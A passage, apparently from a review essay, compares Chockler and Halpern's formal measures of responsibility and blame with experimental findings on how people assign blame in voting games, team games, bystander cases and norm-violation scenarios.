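| Unequal, equal, unequal | 1.68 | 0.07 | **2.39** |
| Equal, unequal, unequal | 0.11 | 1.83 | **2.33** |
| Unequal, equal, equal | 1.33 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Equal, unequal, equal | 0.17 | 1.43 | 0.08 |
| Equal, equal, unequal | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

Bartling and colleagues call the voter in bold pivotal. On average, receivers took 2.12 points from this voter and 1.72 from the other voter who had chosen the unequal split while the result was still open. The difference is significant overall, but when each sequence is considered separately, it is significant only in the two where the voter who completed the majority voted last.

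This result is not evidence for 1/(k+1), because Chockler and Halpern define "pivotal" differently. By their definition, both members of the majority in a 2–1 vote are pivotal and have a degree of responsibility of 1, whatever order they voted in, assuming the other votes would have stayed the same. When all three voters choose the unequal split, each has a degree of 1/2, but receivers punished the third voter only about half as much as the other two.

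A more detailed model could explain the leniency towards the third voter. As with Suzy and Billy's rocks, one can add a variable, in this case for whether the third vote decides the outcome. The third voter is then not a cause if the first two have already agreed. But this model still treats the first two voters alike, so it doesn't explain why people give extra punishment to the voter who completes the majority.

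Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame fits these results better. When the first two voters disagree, a third voter who chooses the unequal split knows that this will bring it about, so their degree of blame is 1. Someone who chose it earlier couldn't be sure their vote would matter, so their degree is lower. The degree of blame can also be above 0 for someone who votes for the unequal split and loses, and receivers did punish such voters. But it is 0 for someone who chooses the unequal split after the first two have chosen the equal one, and receivers still took 0.92 points from that voter.

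The most direct comparison for k is between unanimous and 2–1 votes for the unequal split. Voters who chose it lost an average of 1.40 points after a unanimous vote and 2.00 after a 2–1 vote, as one would expect if punishment falls when k rises from 0 to 1. But the total taken from these voters hardly changed, at about 4.2 and 4.0 points. Receivers may instead have divided a similar amount of punishment among more people, and the limit of 7 points for the whole group could have encouraged this.

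How someone voted mattered more for punishment than whether they completed the majority. By itself, voting for the unequal split explained 24% of the variation in punishment, while completing the majority for it explained 12%. In a regression that included all the motives Bartling and colleagues considered, completing the majority still added 0.40 points to the punishment.

Some voters seem to have expected this. The researchers asked voters what they would do in every position, and 43 of the 72 always chose the unequal split when they voted last and the first two had disagreed. Nine of these 43 chose the equal split when they voted second and the first voter had chosen the unequal one, which left the decision to the third voter. Second voters in that position earned more on average by choosing the equal split (7.75 points) than the unequal one (7.10 points), because the lighter punishment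 more than made up for the risk of losing the vote.

### Five voters, with rewards

Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Blame and praise*, ran a larger version of the game, with five voters and five recipients in each group. The voters again chose in turn between a fair and an unfair split. Some recipients could only punish voters, some could only reward them, and some could do both. Each of these conditions had about 30 recipients. With five voters, we can compare the person who completes the majority with two earlier supporters of the same result, and with people who voted for it after it was settled.

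The table shows the average points for those who voted for the result. The figures for the fourth and fifth supporters come from an earlier version of the paper by Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022), in *Blame and Praise*.

| Voter | Punishment for an unfair result | Reward for a fair result |
|---|---|---|
| First to support it | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Third, completing the majority | 1.52 | 1.19 |
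| Fourth | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Fifth | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Recipients punished the third supporter significantly more than the first two. The pattern for rewards was similar, though the evidence was a little weaker. When recipients could both punish and reward, they didn't treat the third supporter significantly differently from the first two.

How people voted was again the best single predictor of how recipients treated them. When the unfair split lost, recipients still punished those who had voted for it, taking an average of about 0.8 points from each, compared with almost nothing from those who had voted for the fair split. Under 1/(k+1), the losing voters have no responsibility for the fair result, and there was no unfair result for them to be responsible for. Punishment evidently reflects disapproval of a vote as well as responsibility for the result, so it is an imperfect test of the formula.

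The averages also hide differences between recipients. In the condition with only punishment, about 30% of recipients punished little or not at all. Most recipients mainly punished voters who could still affect the result, especially the one who completed the majority, while a smaller group punished anyone who had voted for the unfair split. With only 30 people, the sizes of these groups are very uncertain. The researchers also tracked recipients' eye movements and found that recipients paid no special attention to the voter who completed the majority. If anyone drew extra attention, it was the first voter to support the result.

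The extra punishment for completing the majority may not be robust. *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2023 thesis from the Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, did not replicate Bartling and colleagues' main result. Recipients' punishments depended instead on how unkind the vote was.

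## How do expectations and moral norms change the ratings?

The number of changes, k, depends only on a model's equations and on what everyone did. Two acts that have the same role in the equations therefore have the same k, even if one was forbidden, unkind or out of character and the other was not. People often rate such acts very differently.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) discusses an example from Knobe and Fraser. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both groups take them. One day a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to take an important message. People rated how much they agreed that the professor or the assistant had caused the problem, on a scale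 from −3 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

In the obvious model, the problem arises only if both people take a pen. Each person is therefore pivotal, with k = 0 and a degree of responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern's weights don't distinguish between them either, because no other variable has to change.

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average ratings were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. In a version that allowed professors to take pens too, the averages were 3.0 and 3.53. Changing the rule for professors raised the assistant's rating by about a point, although the assistant did the same thing, with permission, in both versions.

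### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

Halpern and Hitchcock keep the Halpern-Pearl definition of cause but add an ordering that ranks some worlds as more normal than others. A world is an assignment of a value to every variable in the model. "Normal" covers what usually happens as well as what morality, the law or an office policy requires.

The ordering limits which contingencies count. An act is a cause only if changing it would prevent the outcome in some world at least as normal as the actual one. The ordering also grades the causes that remain, since an act is a better cause if the most normal world of this kind ranks higher. The pen example involves three worlds:

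| World | Professor | Assistant | Problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | takes a pen | takes a pen | yes |
| Shows that the professor's act mattered | takes none | takes a pen | no |
| Shows that the assistant's act mattered | takes a pen | takes none | no |

The second world, where nobody breaks the rule, is more normal than the third, where the professor still breaks it. This makes the professor's act the better cause even though k is 0 for both.

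How much the two acts differ as causes depends on what is normal for the assistant. If taking a pen and leaving it are equally normal, the third world is as normal as what happened, and the assistant's act is still a cause, though a weaker one. But in the story, assistants typically take pens. On a strict reading, this makes the third world less normal than what happened, so the assistant's act is not a cause. Putting this revised definition of cause into the formula 1/(k+1) would give the professor 1 and the assistant 0. Halpern and Hitchcock don't combine the definition with the formula, and they describe the degree of responsibility as quite different in spirit from their own grading.

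Some worlds can't be ranked against each other by normality. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The original definition counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. But the poisoning in that world is abnormal, and so is the antidote in the actual world. Halpern and Hitchcock treat the two worlds as incomparable rather than equally normal, so the antidote fails the test. In his earlier version, *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern put all worlds on a single scale, so he had to rank the world with the poisoning as less normal.

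The ordering gives no amounts, so it can't predict how large the gap between the professor and the assistant should be. It is also very flexible. Philosophers disagree about whether a neighbour's failure to water someone's flowers in hot weather is a cause of the flowers' death, and Halpern and Hitchcock show that different orderings can reproduce four positions in this dispute. They consider this an advantage because they want to represent disagreements, not settle them. But an ordering can explain people's ratings only if researchers fix it before seeing the ratings. The pen example meets this requirement because the department has a stated policy. A norm like "don't cause problems" would not, because researchers would have to know who caused the problem before they could tell who broke the norm.

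### When one act would have been enough

In the pen example, both acts were necessary for the problem to occur. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, compared such conjunctive cases with disjunctive ones. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector, which requires two people in the conjunctive version and only one in the disjunctive version. Suzy is always allowed to be there, but Billy is allowed only in some versions.

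The researchers recruited 480 people and analysed the ratings from the 426 who correctly answered questions about the rule and the detector. Each participant read one version of one of four stories and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that Billy had caused the outcome. A second experiment, with 370 people in the analysis, replaced forbidden acts with statistically unlikely events, such as a very high roll of the dice.

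| Type of norm | What the outcome needed | Norm kept | Norm broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule about what people may do | both causes | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Rule about what people may do | either cause | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| What usually happens | both causes | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| What usually happens | either cause | 4.67 | 3.89 |

Breaking a norm made something seem more of a cause when the outcome needed both causes, and less of one when either was enough. Icard and colleagues call these effects abnormal inflation and abnormal deflation. Earlier experiments had shown that Billy's behaviour also affects Suzy's rating. When the detector needs two people, Suzy seems less of a cause if Billy has no right to be there. This effect, called supersession, doesn't occur when the detector needs only one person.

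The formula 1/(k+1) gives each person 1 when the detector needs two people and 1/2 when it needs one, regardless of who has permission to be there. It therefore can't produce inflation, deflation or supersession. It correctly predicts that Suzy's rating stays the same when one person is enough, but only because it predicts that norms never affect ratings. When Billy has broken no rule, it also gets the order wrong, because people agreed more strongly that he was the cause when one person was enough (4.18) than when two were needed (3.37).

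Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering doesn't predict deflation either. When either person is enough, the only world in which Billy or Suzy makes a difference is the one where both stay away, so the two tie. If Billy has no right to be in the room, his absence makes that world more normal, which if anything should raise his rating.

Icard and colleagues explain all four results with a measure based on how people might imagine alternatives. Sometimes people imagine that the cause was absent and check whether the outcome disappears, which tests whether the cause was necessary. Sometimes they imagine that it was present and check whether the outcome would follow even if other things had been slightly different, which tests whether it was sufficient. The more normal the cause, the more often they imagine it present. If P(C) is how often they do so, then

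strength = (1 − P(C)) · necessity + P(C) · sufficiency.

When the outcome needs both C and another cause, A, C has necessity 1 and sufficiency P(A), so its strength is 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A). When either cause alone is enough, C has necessity 0 and sufficiency 1, so its strength is P(C).

For example, suppose P is 0.8 for a normal event and 0.2 for an abnormal one. If A is normal, making C abnormal raises C's strength from 0.84 to 0.96 when the outcome needs both events, but lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 when either is enough. If C is normal, making A abnormal lowers C's strength from 0.84 to 0.36 when both are needed and leaves it at 0.8 when either is enough.

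The measure predicts the directions of the effects correctly, but their sizes less convincingly. If P(C) falls by d, the measure rises by (1 − P(A)) · d when both causes are needed (inflation) and falls by d when either is enough (deflation). Deflation should therefore be at least as large as inflation, but in the ratings it was smaller, at 0.93 points against 2.24 for forbidden acts and 0.78 against 1.00 for unlikely events. This comparison assumes that ratings rise in proportion to the measure, which Icard and colleagues don't claim.

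The factor 1 − P(A) also implies that breaking a norm should raise someone's rating more if the other person has broken one too. With the numbers above, making C abnormal adds 0.12 to C's rating when A is normal and 0.48 when A is abnormal. Knobe and Icard later tested this kind of interaction with 1,008 people and found support for it.

### What an act reveals about a person

Norm effects on causal ratings leave open how expectations affect responsibility. Many theories predict that people get more credit or blame for unexpected acts, but Johnson and Rips found that people got more credit for a good result when they had chosen the option most likely to succeed. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018), in *Lucky or clever?*, try to explain both findings. In their account, responsibility depends on what an act reveals about the person as well as on its causal role:

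responsibility = a + w₁ · (change in expected future success) + w₂ · 1/(k+1).

To calculate the change, an observer first infers what kind of person would act this way. The model has three types. An average goalkeeper facing a penalty tends to dive towards the striker's usual side, a skilled one can often tell where this particular shot will go, and an unskilled one misreads the signs and tends to dive the wrong way. All three are somewhat inconsistent in their choices.

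Suppose a striker who shoots to one side 80% of the time shoots to the other, and the goalkeeper dives there and saves the shot. With the randomness the researchers fitted to people's answers, an average goalkeeper would dive to that side with probability 0.29, a skilled one with probability 0.82 and an unskilled one with probability 0.18. If all three types are equally common, the probability that this goalkeeper is skilled rises from 1/3 to 0.63. For a save on the striker's usual side, it rises only to 0.48, because an average goalkeeper would probably have dived there too. The unexpected save therefore earns more credit.

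The same calculation can reverse the result in a game of chance. Suppose a contestant predicts which colour a spinner will land on, and an observer thinks nobody can foresee this. The contestant can then only be average or unskilled. Assume these are equally likely. The probability that the contestant is unskilled is 0.39 if they correctly bet on a colour with a 20% chance, and 0.20 if they correctly bet on a colour with an 80% chance. The correct bet on the less likely colour suggests poorer judgment, so it earns less credit.

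In the main experiment, 41 people judged goalkeepers and 42 judged contestants in a spinner game. The chosen option had a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success, and it either succeeded or failed. Participants rated credit or blame from 0 to 100. When the option failed, both groups gave more blame the less likely it had been to succeed. When it succeeded, unexpected choices earned goalkeepers more credit and contestants less. There were only two options, so choosing the other one would always have reversed the result. Every goalkeeper and contestant therefore had k = 0, and 1/(k+1) predicts none of these differences.

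The researchers then repeated the experiment with 82 people, this time telling them about the three types and asking which type each player probably was. The goalkeeper results were much the same, but average credit for contestants hardly varied with the odds because people split into two groups of about equal size. One group gave more credit for unexpected successes and tended to see them as signs of skill, while the other was more reluctant to believe in skill and gave more credit for expected successes. This difference between the groups is better evidence for the account than the overall fit, because the researchers inferred people's initial beliefs about the three types from their later answers.

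A third experiment varied k. Forty-one people judged gardeners who chose between two fertilisers, one with a 30% chance of making a flower grow and the other with a 70% chance. Participants also learned what the fertiliser the gardener did not choose would have done. If it would have led to the same result, one fact must change before the gardener's choice is pivotal, so k = 1 and the causal part of the model falls from 1 to 1/2. People held gardeners more responsible when their choice was pivotal.

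### Fonts and corporal punishment

Skill matters little in a committee vote, but a vote can reveal what someone wants. Langenhoff and colleagues measured how much a vote revealed by how surprising it was. They used party affiliation to create expectations in Experiments 1 and 2, and the moral content of the policy in Experiments 3 and 4.

The analysis of Experiment 3 included 236 people, after checks excluded 78 others. Each person judged members of five-person committees that had passed a policy. One group rated how responsible members were for changing the font of all government documents to Arial, and a second rated how responsible they were for introducing corporal punishment in schools. A third group rated how morally wrong it was to vote for corporal punishment. The table gives each group's average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, and regression estimates.

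| | Font, responsibility | Corporal punishment, responsibility | Corporal punishment, wrongfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 66.11 | 78.42 | 88.60 |
| Effect of one unit of 1/(k+1) | 38.40 | 9.05 | −0.10 |
| Effect of each additional yes voter | −2.77 | −3.71 | 0.17 |

The effect of 1/(k+1) was much smaller in the vote on corporal punishment than in the vote on the font, and may have been zero, since its 95% interval runs from −6 to 23. Judgments of wrongfulness didn't depend on the voting pattern.

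Langenhoff and colleagues suggest that people cared more about members' characters when the policy was bad. But the experiment didn't measure surprise or any other judgment of character. The high average for corporal punishment also left less room for ratings to rise. And the checks removed people who thought corporal punishment was neutral or good, and they might have paid more attention to the vote count.

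Experiment 4, in which ratings of responsibility fell with k much as 1/(k+1) predicts, also tested the role of moral content. Its 50 participants judged 24 votes, including one on banning children not vaccinated against chickenpox from school. They rated how bad the policy was, then how important and surprising one member's yes vote was, how responsible the member was for the policy passing and how wrong the vote was. The researchers put each person's ratings on a common scale and used importance and surprise to predict the other two judgments:

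| Judgment | Effect of importance | Effect of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Wrongfulness | −0.06 | 0.43 |

Importance mattered more for responsibility, and surprise mattered more for wrongfulness. Individual participants mostly showed the same pattern. Importance alone was the best model of responsibility for 31 people, and a combination of importance and surprise was best for 11. For wrongfulness, surprise alone was best for 32. Across the 24 votes, average responsibility and wrongfulness ratings had a correlation of only 0.04.

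The finding about surprise is hard to interpret, however. Ratings of how bad the policy was correlated at 0.96 with wrongfulness and at 0.83 with surprise. The regression did not include badness, so surprise may have predicted wrongfulness only because people find votes for bad policies both surprising and wrong.

Langenhoff and colleagues also predicted that importance would affect responsibility ratings less, and surprise would affect them more, when the policy was bad. They report that neither prediction held. This is right for importance, but their regression seems to support the prediction about surprise. They coded neutral policies as −0.5 and bad ones as 0.5, so a positive interaction between badness and surprise means that surprise mattered more for bad policies. The estimate was 0.08, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.13. They write that they expected a negative estimate, which looks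 like a slip. The effect is tiny in any case. Ten extra points of surprise added about one point of responsibility for a bad policy and almost nothing for a neutral one.

Moral content mattered much more in Experiment 3 than in Experiment 4, possibly because the questions were worded differently. In Experiment 3, people judged responsibility for corporal punishment being introduced in schools, while in Experiment 4 they judged responsibility for the policy passing. Langenhoff and colleagues suggest that people took the first question to be about moral responsibility and the second to be about causal responsibility.

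### Are people judging cause or blame?

Researchers disagree about whether norms are also part of ordinary causal judgment. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that they are, because we pick out causes partly to find the best place to intervene. If the pens keep running out, it makes more sense to stop the professors than the assistants. Halpern and Hitchcock add that the equations of a causal model can be objective even if judgments about particular causes depend on norms.

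The other view is that people asked about cause are partly answering a question about blame. Alicke and colleagues argue that the wish to blame someone biases causal judgments, while Samland and Waldmann argue that norm effects depend on how people understand the question. If either is right, 1/(k+1) could still measure causal responsibility well, since the ratings would also reflect something else. If norms are instead part of causal judgment, the formula is incomplete even as a measure of causal responsibility.

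Deflation is the best evidence for the first view. Billy is more blameworthy when he has no right to be in the room, so if blame explained the ratings, people should see him as more of a cause whether it takes one person or two to trigger the detector. But when one is enough, they see him as less of a cause. Unlikely events also affect ratings when nobody is to blame. In one game, a player wins only if a coin lands heads and the dice total is high enough, and people are less inclined to say that the player won because of the coin if the dice roll was unlikely. Samland and Waldmann prefer separate explanations for rules and for probabilities, in which case the coin and dice results would be little evidence about Billy. But the same reversal between conjunctive and disjunctive cases occurred with both kinds of norm, and a single explanation accounts for that more easily.

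Other results suggest that blame also plays some part. In Icard and colleagues' first experiment, inflation was weaker in the only story with a good outcome, a car starting. They suggest that people may be reluctant to credit someone who behaved badly with something good, but they accept that several processes could be at work. People are also more inclined to call someone a cause of an outcome if that person broke a silly rule unrelated to it, even when they consider the outcome just as foreseeable. It is hard to see how breaking such a rule could make the person more responsible, so this looks more like a bias than a considered judgment.

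## Does expected responsibility match the blame people assign?

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is an expected degree of responsibility, so a proper test of it has to vary what the agent knew or believed. Most of the team experiments asked about blame or responsibility without varying either. Lagnado and colleagues studied only teams whose members shared the same beliefs, knowledge and intentions. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) say in *Attributing Responsibility* that they treat blame as responsibility for a bad outcome because their experiments did not vary what players knew.

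Still, players in a team game act before they know how their teammates will do, so we can work out what the definition predicts for them and compare it with the ratings.

### What the definition predicts for teams

The calculation here applies the definition to the teams in the 2013 experiment, assuming that each teammate succeeds with probability 1/2. It is not a published result.

For teams of two, the calculation is the same as for Jack and Bill's votes. A's degree of blame for failing is 3/4 on a conjunctive team, which loses if either player fails, and 1/2 on a disjunctive team, which loses only if both fail.

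In a conjunctive team of four, between zero and three teammates may fail along with A. The degree of blame is

1/8 · 1 + 3/8 · 1/2 + 3/8 · 1/3 + 1/8 · 1/4 = 15/32.

In a disjunctive team of four, all three teammates must fail for the team to lose, which gives 1/8. The table also shows A's blame once A learns the team has lost, and A's expected responsibility for a win if A succeeds.

| Team | Blame for failing | The same, given that the team lost | Credit for succeeding |
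|---|---|---|---|
| Two, both needed | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Two, one enough | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Four, all needed | 15/32 | 15/32 | 1/8 |
| Four, one enough | 1/8 | 1 | 15/32 |

In the first column, the conjunctive team scores higher than the disjunctive team of the same size. People's ratings had the same order when everyone failed, while 1/(k+1) gives the reverse order. The conjunctive team scores higher because a failure there is certain to be a cause of a loss, while in a disjunctive team somebody else will probably make up for it. The prediction also holds at probabilities other than 1/2, as long as teammates succeed more than a third of the time in teams of two, or more than about 30% of the time in teams of four.

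The definition also does well with the four mixed teams in which everyone failed. Under the 2005 definition of cause, A's degree of blame is 15/16, 2/3, 7/24 and 3/16 in the teams where A's average ratings were 66, 54, 31 and 25. (The 2004 definition changes the last two values but not the order.)

These predictions differ from those of expected pivotality, although *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* equates the two measures in a footnote. Expected pivotality counts only situations in which k = 0, so it gives 1/2 for both kinds of two-person team. The degree of blame also counts situations in which A is one of several causes, which raises its value for the conjunctive team to 3/4.

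For successes, the same calculation gives more credit to someone in a disjunctive team, where one success guarantees a win, but people gave more credit to someone in a conjunctive team. Anticipated credit, which Gerstenberg and colleagues use to explain criticality, is higher in the conjunctive team whether the team wins or loses, so it matches the order of people's judgments in both cases.

The advantage for failures also depends on ignoring the team's result. If a disjunctive team has lost, everyone must have failed, so A was pivotal and A's blame rises to 1, above the conjunctive team's. In the mixed teams, learning only that the team lost leaves the order unchanged. But participants also saw every player's result, which leaves only one possible situation, so the degree of blame is just 1/(k+1).

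People also can't have been relying only on what players knew beforehand. In the team that needed A, B and at least one of C and D to succeed, A's degree of blame for failing is 2/3 whatever the others did. But A's average rating ranged from 48 to 90 depending on the others' results.

The pattern also appears when the parts being judged have no beliefs, which is another reason for doubt. Lagnado and Gerstenberg showed 38 people machines with the same structures as the team game, made of working and broken components, and asked how far a component had caused the machine to pass or fail a test. The average ratings correlated at 0.95 with those for the team game. Components have no expectations of each other, and although an observer could have expectations about them, the ratings would then reflect the observer's epistemic state rather than the agent's.

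Lagnado and Gerstenberg also describe a study by Spellman and Kincannon in which two people shoot a third at the same moment. Participants rated each shooter as more of a cause when either shot was enough to kill than when both were necessary. If each shooter thought the other would fire with probability q, the degree of blame is the same as for Jack's vote: 1 − q/2 when either shot was enough and q when both were necessary. The definition therefore agrees with the ratings only if q is below 2/3, but q would presumably be much higher for two people who had planned the murder together. The comparison is rough because participants rated causation rather than blame, and a shot that kills by itself may also seem a better shot.

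### Bystanders

The bystander effect looks like a more promising case for the definition. Suppose several people watch an attack that any one of them could stop, but nobody does. As Lagnado and colleagues point out, 1/(k+1) can't explain why people feel less responsible when others present could also help. Each bystander was pivotal, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, however many there were.

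The degree of blame does fall. If n people are present and each of the others independently helps with probability q, a passive bystander is a cause of the victim's going without help only if all n − 1 of the others are passive too. The degree of blame is therefore (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹:

| People present | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
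| 10 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The definition also handles a variation described by Lagnado and colleagues, in which there are three attackers and all three observers must step in. The researchers' intuition is that each observer is more critical here than with only one attacker. With q = 1/2, a passive observer's degree of blame is 7/12 when all three are needed and 1/4 when one is enough.

However, the match with the evidence is only in direction. The classic finding concerns how responsible bystanders feel, not how much other people blame them. Lagnado and colleagues expect a lone bystander to be held more responsible than each member of a group, partly because the lone bystander knew that everything depended on them, but they offer this as an intuition that criticality would explain. Their closest data come from the team games, in which people rated a player as less critical the more teammates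 could do the same job.

The decline also looks too steep. If ten people watch an attack and each thinks every other person has a 50% chance of helping, their degrees of blame add up to only about 0.02, which seems too low for the group as a whole.

One could reply that the bystanders should have expected less of each other, since the definition excuses them only as far as they could reasonably expect somebody else to help. Each person may be less likely to help in a larger group. If the other person in a group of two helps with probability 0.5, and each of the other four in a group of five helps with probability 0.16, a passive bystander's degree of blame is about 1/2 in both groups. Someone who has watched the others do nothing for several minutes also has little reason left to think they will act, and as q approaches 0 the degree of blame returns to 1.

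### Athletes who know the score

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) come closer to a direct test in *When contributions make a difference*, because they varied what the agents knew. In their first experiment, 41 people judged 32 teams in an invented Olympic sport. Each team had three athletes, who performed one after another and each scored from 0 to 10. A team needed a total of at least 15 to qualify. Participants read that later athletes knew the earlier scores. The participants saw the scores one at a time, then rated each athlete's blame or credit from 0 to 10.

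In some teams, the first two athletes settled the result. If they had 4 points or fewer between them, the team could not qualify even with a perfect score from the last athlete. If they had 15 or more, the team had already qualified. In the second experiment, 78 other people judged the same teams but read that the athletes did not know each other's scores.

The clearest comparison is within the eight teams whose three athletes all got the same score, because performance can't explain any difference in their ratings. The table shows the last athlete's average rating minus the average for the first two.

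| | Result already certain | Result still open |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the scores, blame | −1.97 | 0.11 |
| Knew the scores, credit | −2.79 | −0.71 |
| Didn't know, blame | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| Didn't know, credit | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The last athlete got much less blame and credit when the result was already certain, but only if she knew the earlier scores. Participants saw the scores in the same order in both experiments, so their own knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Blame and credit in the second experiment also didn't depend on whether the athletes had performed in turn or at the same time.

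The formula 1/(k+1) can't produce this pattern, because it ignores what each athlete knew. The order of the athletes doesn't matter either, since the rule adds up their scores. If all three score 1, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one other score must change before any of them could have rescued the team. If all three score 3, each has a degree of 1, because each could have rescued the team by scoring 9.

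The degree of blame fits better. When nobody knows the other scores, athletes with equal scores face the same uncertainty and have equal blame, which is what the last two rows suggest. When the last athlete knows the other scores, she considers only one situation possible, so her degree of blame in a team that scores 1, 1 and 1 is 1/2. If the first two athletes think every later score from 0 to 10 is equally likely, their degrees of blame are about 0.71 and 0.82, respectively.

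The fit is worse when the result is still open before the last athlete's turn. She then knows that the result depends on her, and her degree of blame is 1. In a team that scores 3, 3 and 3, the same assumption gives the first two athletes degrees of about 0.57 and 0.73. If people's judgments matched these values, they would have blamed the last athlete much more than the others, but the difference was only 0.11 points. For open wins, they gave her less credit than they gave the others.

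People also blamed the last athlete significantly more for a low score than for a high one when she knew her team had already lost. Her degree of blame is 1/2 in either case, because one other score would have to change before hers could decide the result. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that a good score shows she could have made a difference if her teammates had done better, while a bad score leaves this in doubt. She may have been unable to do better, or she may have stopped trying because the team had already lost. Only an athlete who knows the result has the second excuse, which gives another explanation of why knowledge mattered.

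The two knowledge conditions were separate experiments with separately recruited participants, which weakens the comparison. But the difference was large for credit. Across the teams with unequal scores, certainty lowered the last athlete's credit by 2.95 points when she knew the earlier scores and by 0.40 when she didn't. It lowered her blame by 0.91 and 0.23 points, respectively.

### What the agent could not know

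The degree of blame shouldn't depend on facts the agent had no way of knowing. Gerstenberg and Lagnado report a small experiment bearing on this, in which 21 people saw two penalty kicks side by side. In both, the goalkeeper dived the wrong way and the striker scored. One shot was close enough to the centre that the goalkeeper would have saved it by diving the other way, while the other was too close to the post for him to reach.

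Of the 21 participants, 14 blamed the goalkeeper more for the shot he could have saved, and seven blamed him equally for both. If he couldn't tell before diving where the ball would go, his expected responsibility was the same for both shots. Two thirds of the participants therefore seem to have judged him by whether he could actually have saved the shot, though seeing the two shots together may have encouraged them to look for a difference.

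In *The Dice are Cast*, Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev (2010) separated choice from luck more thoroughly. Eighty participants judged computer players who played in groups of three. Each player bought one of three dice and rolled it, and the group won 30 pence to share if the rolls added up to more than 10. The 1-penny die tended to roll low, the 3-pence die was fair, and the 5-pence die tended to roll high. Participants saw each player's die and roll, then rated the player's blame or credit from 0 to 10.

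A player choosing a die knows the odds but not the roll. Two players who choose the same die therefore have the same degree of blame for a loss, even if one rolls a 1 and the other a 6. On average, people considered both the choice of die and the roll. The choice of die explained 27% of the variation in ratings, the roll 22%, and the two together 30%.

Participants differed in ways the averages don't show. Forty-five of them also judged 14 extra cases in which the die chosen and the number rolled were uncorrelated. The researchers used earlier ratings to class 29 of these people as judging mainly by the choice of die and 16 as judging mainly by the roll, and ratings of the extra cases were consistent with this. When a player had paid for the best die and rolled the lowest number, the first group gave that player the least blame for a loss and the most credit for a win. The second group's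 ratings followed the numbers rolled.

The larger group, of 29 people, disregarded luck. This seems to support the definition, but they may have been blaming players for free-riding rather than for the expected effect on the players' group. The choice of die also showed how selfish a player was. The cheapest die earned its buyer more on average (2.3 pence a round, against 1.8 for the most expensive) because the others' better dice helped to win the shared prize.

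People may also care more about luck when it affects them. Gerstenberg and colleagues describe an earlier game in which one player chose a die and rolled it to divide $10, and the other could then reward or punish them. The second players responded mainly to the division they got, and the choice of die had only a small effect. Unlike the 80 judges, these players had money at stake, but they were also setting rewards and punishments instead of rating responsibility.

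A real election shows how much ignorance can make blame differ from responsibility. Lagnado and Gerstenberg describe how Bobby McDonald and his opponent tied at 669 votes each for a council seat in Kentucky. McDonald's wife, Katie, hadn't voted. Ten minutes before the polls closed, she had offered to run there, but he had told her one vote wouldn't matter. Assuming she would have voted for him, she was pivotal for his failure to win outright, so her degree of responsibility is 1.

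Her degree of blame is much lower. If the other 1,338 voters were each equally likely to choose either candidate, the chance of a tie was about 2%. Her expected responsibility was higher, about 8%, because she would also have been partly responsible for a defeat. Bobby said he didn't blame her, which fits the low figure, but his reasons were her extra shifts, her studies and their three children. These would have excused her from voting just as well if she had known the race was close.

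### Whose beliefs, and when?

Chockler and Halpern consider three epistemic states, and the athletes' results most clearly support using what the agent actually believed before acting. People seem to start with that belief and then adjust for what happened. The goalkeeper's blame depended on where the ball went, and a sizeable minority of the judges in the dice game based their judgments on the roll.

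People find it harder to judge fairly what the agent should have believed, because they usually consider it after the harm has occurred. In ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, reported in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń found that people thought harm had been more probable when it had occurred than when the outcome was neutral, and that this made them judge the agent more harshly.

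This is different from using the agent's beliefs after the act. A patient's death may rightly change what the doctor believes afterwards, but it is usually weak evidence that she should have seen a large risk beforehand. Suppose a competent doctor would have put the risk at 1%, but a juror who knows about the death puts it at 10%. The juror will then set the doctor's degree of blame ten times too high, despite using the right epistemic state and formula.

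Foresight may affect judgments of cause as well as blame. Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, asked people to rate both cause and blame for key events in sequences that ended badly. Lagnado and colleagues cite this work as evidence that blame depends on what agents know. But Henne et al. (2021) note that the cause and blame ratings were highly correlated, and that describing an action as intentional or unintentional affected both in similar ways. In the formal theory, an agent's state of mind can change the degree of blame but not whether the act was a cause. Either people don't separate cause from blame, or their notion of cause includes some factors that the theory counts only toward blame.

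### Intention beyond belief

In Lagnado and Channon's experiments, people gave intentional actions higher ratings than unintentional ones for both cause and blame. The definition captures intention only through what the agent expected, so it accounts for only some of these findings, as Lagnado and colleagues acknowledge.

Cushman (2008) compared the effects of belief, desire, causation and consequences on several kinds of moral judgment. Judgments of whether an action was wrong depended mainly on the agent's mental states, while judgments of blame and punishment also depended on whether the agent had caused the harm. This is a problem for a degree of blame that uses only prior beliefs, because it gives the same value to a marksman who kills the prisoner and to one who unknowingly fires a blank.

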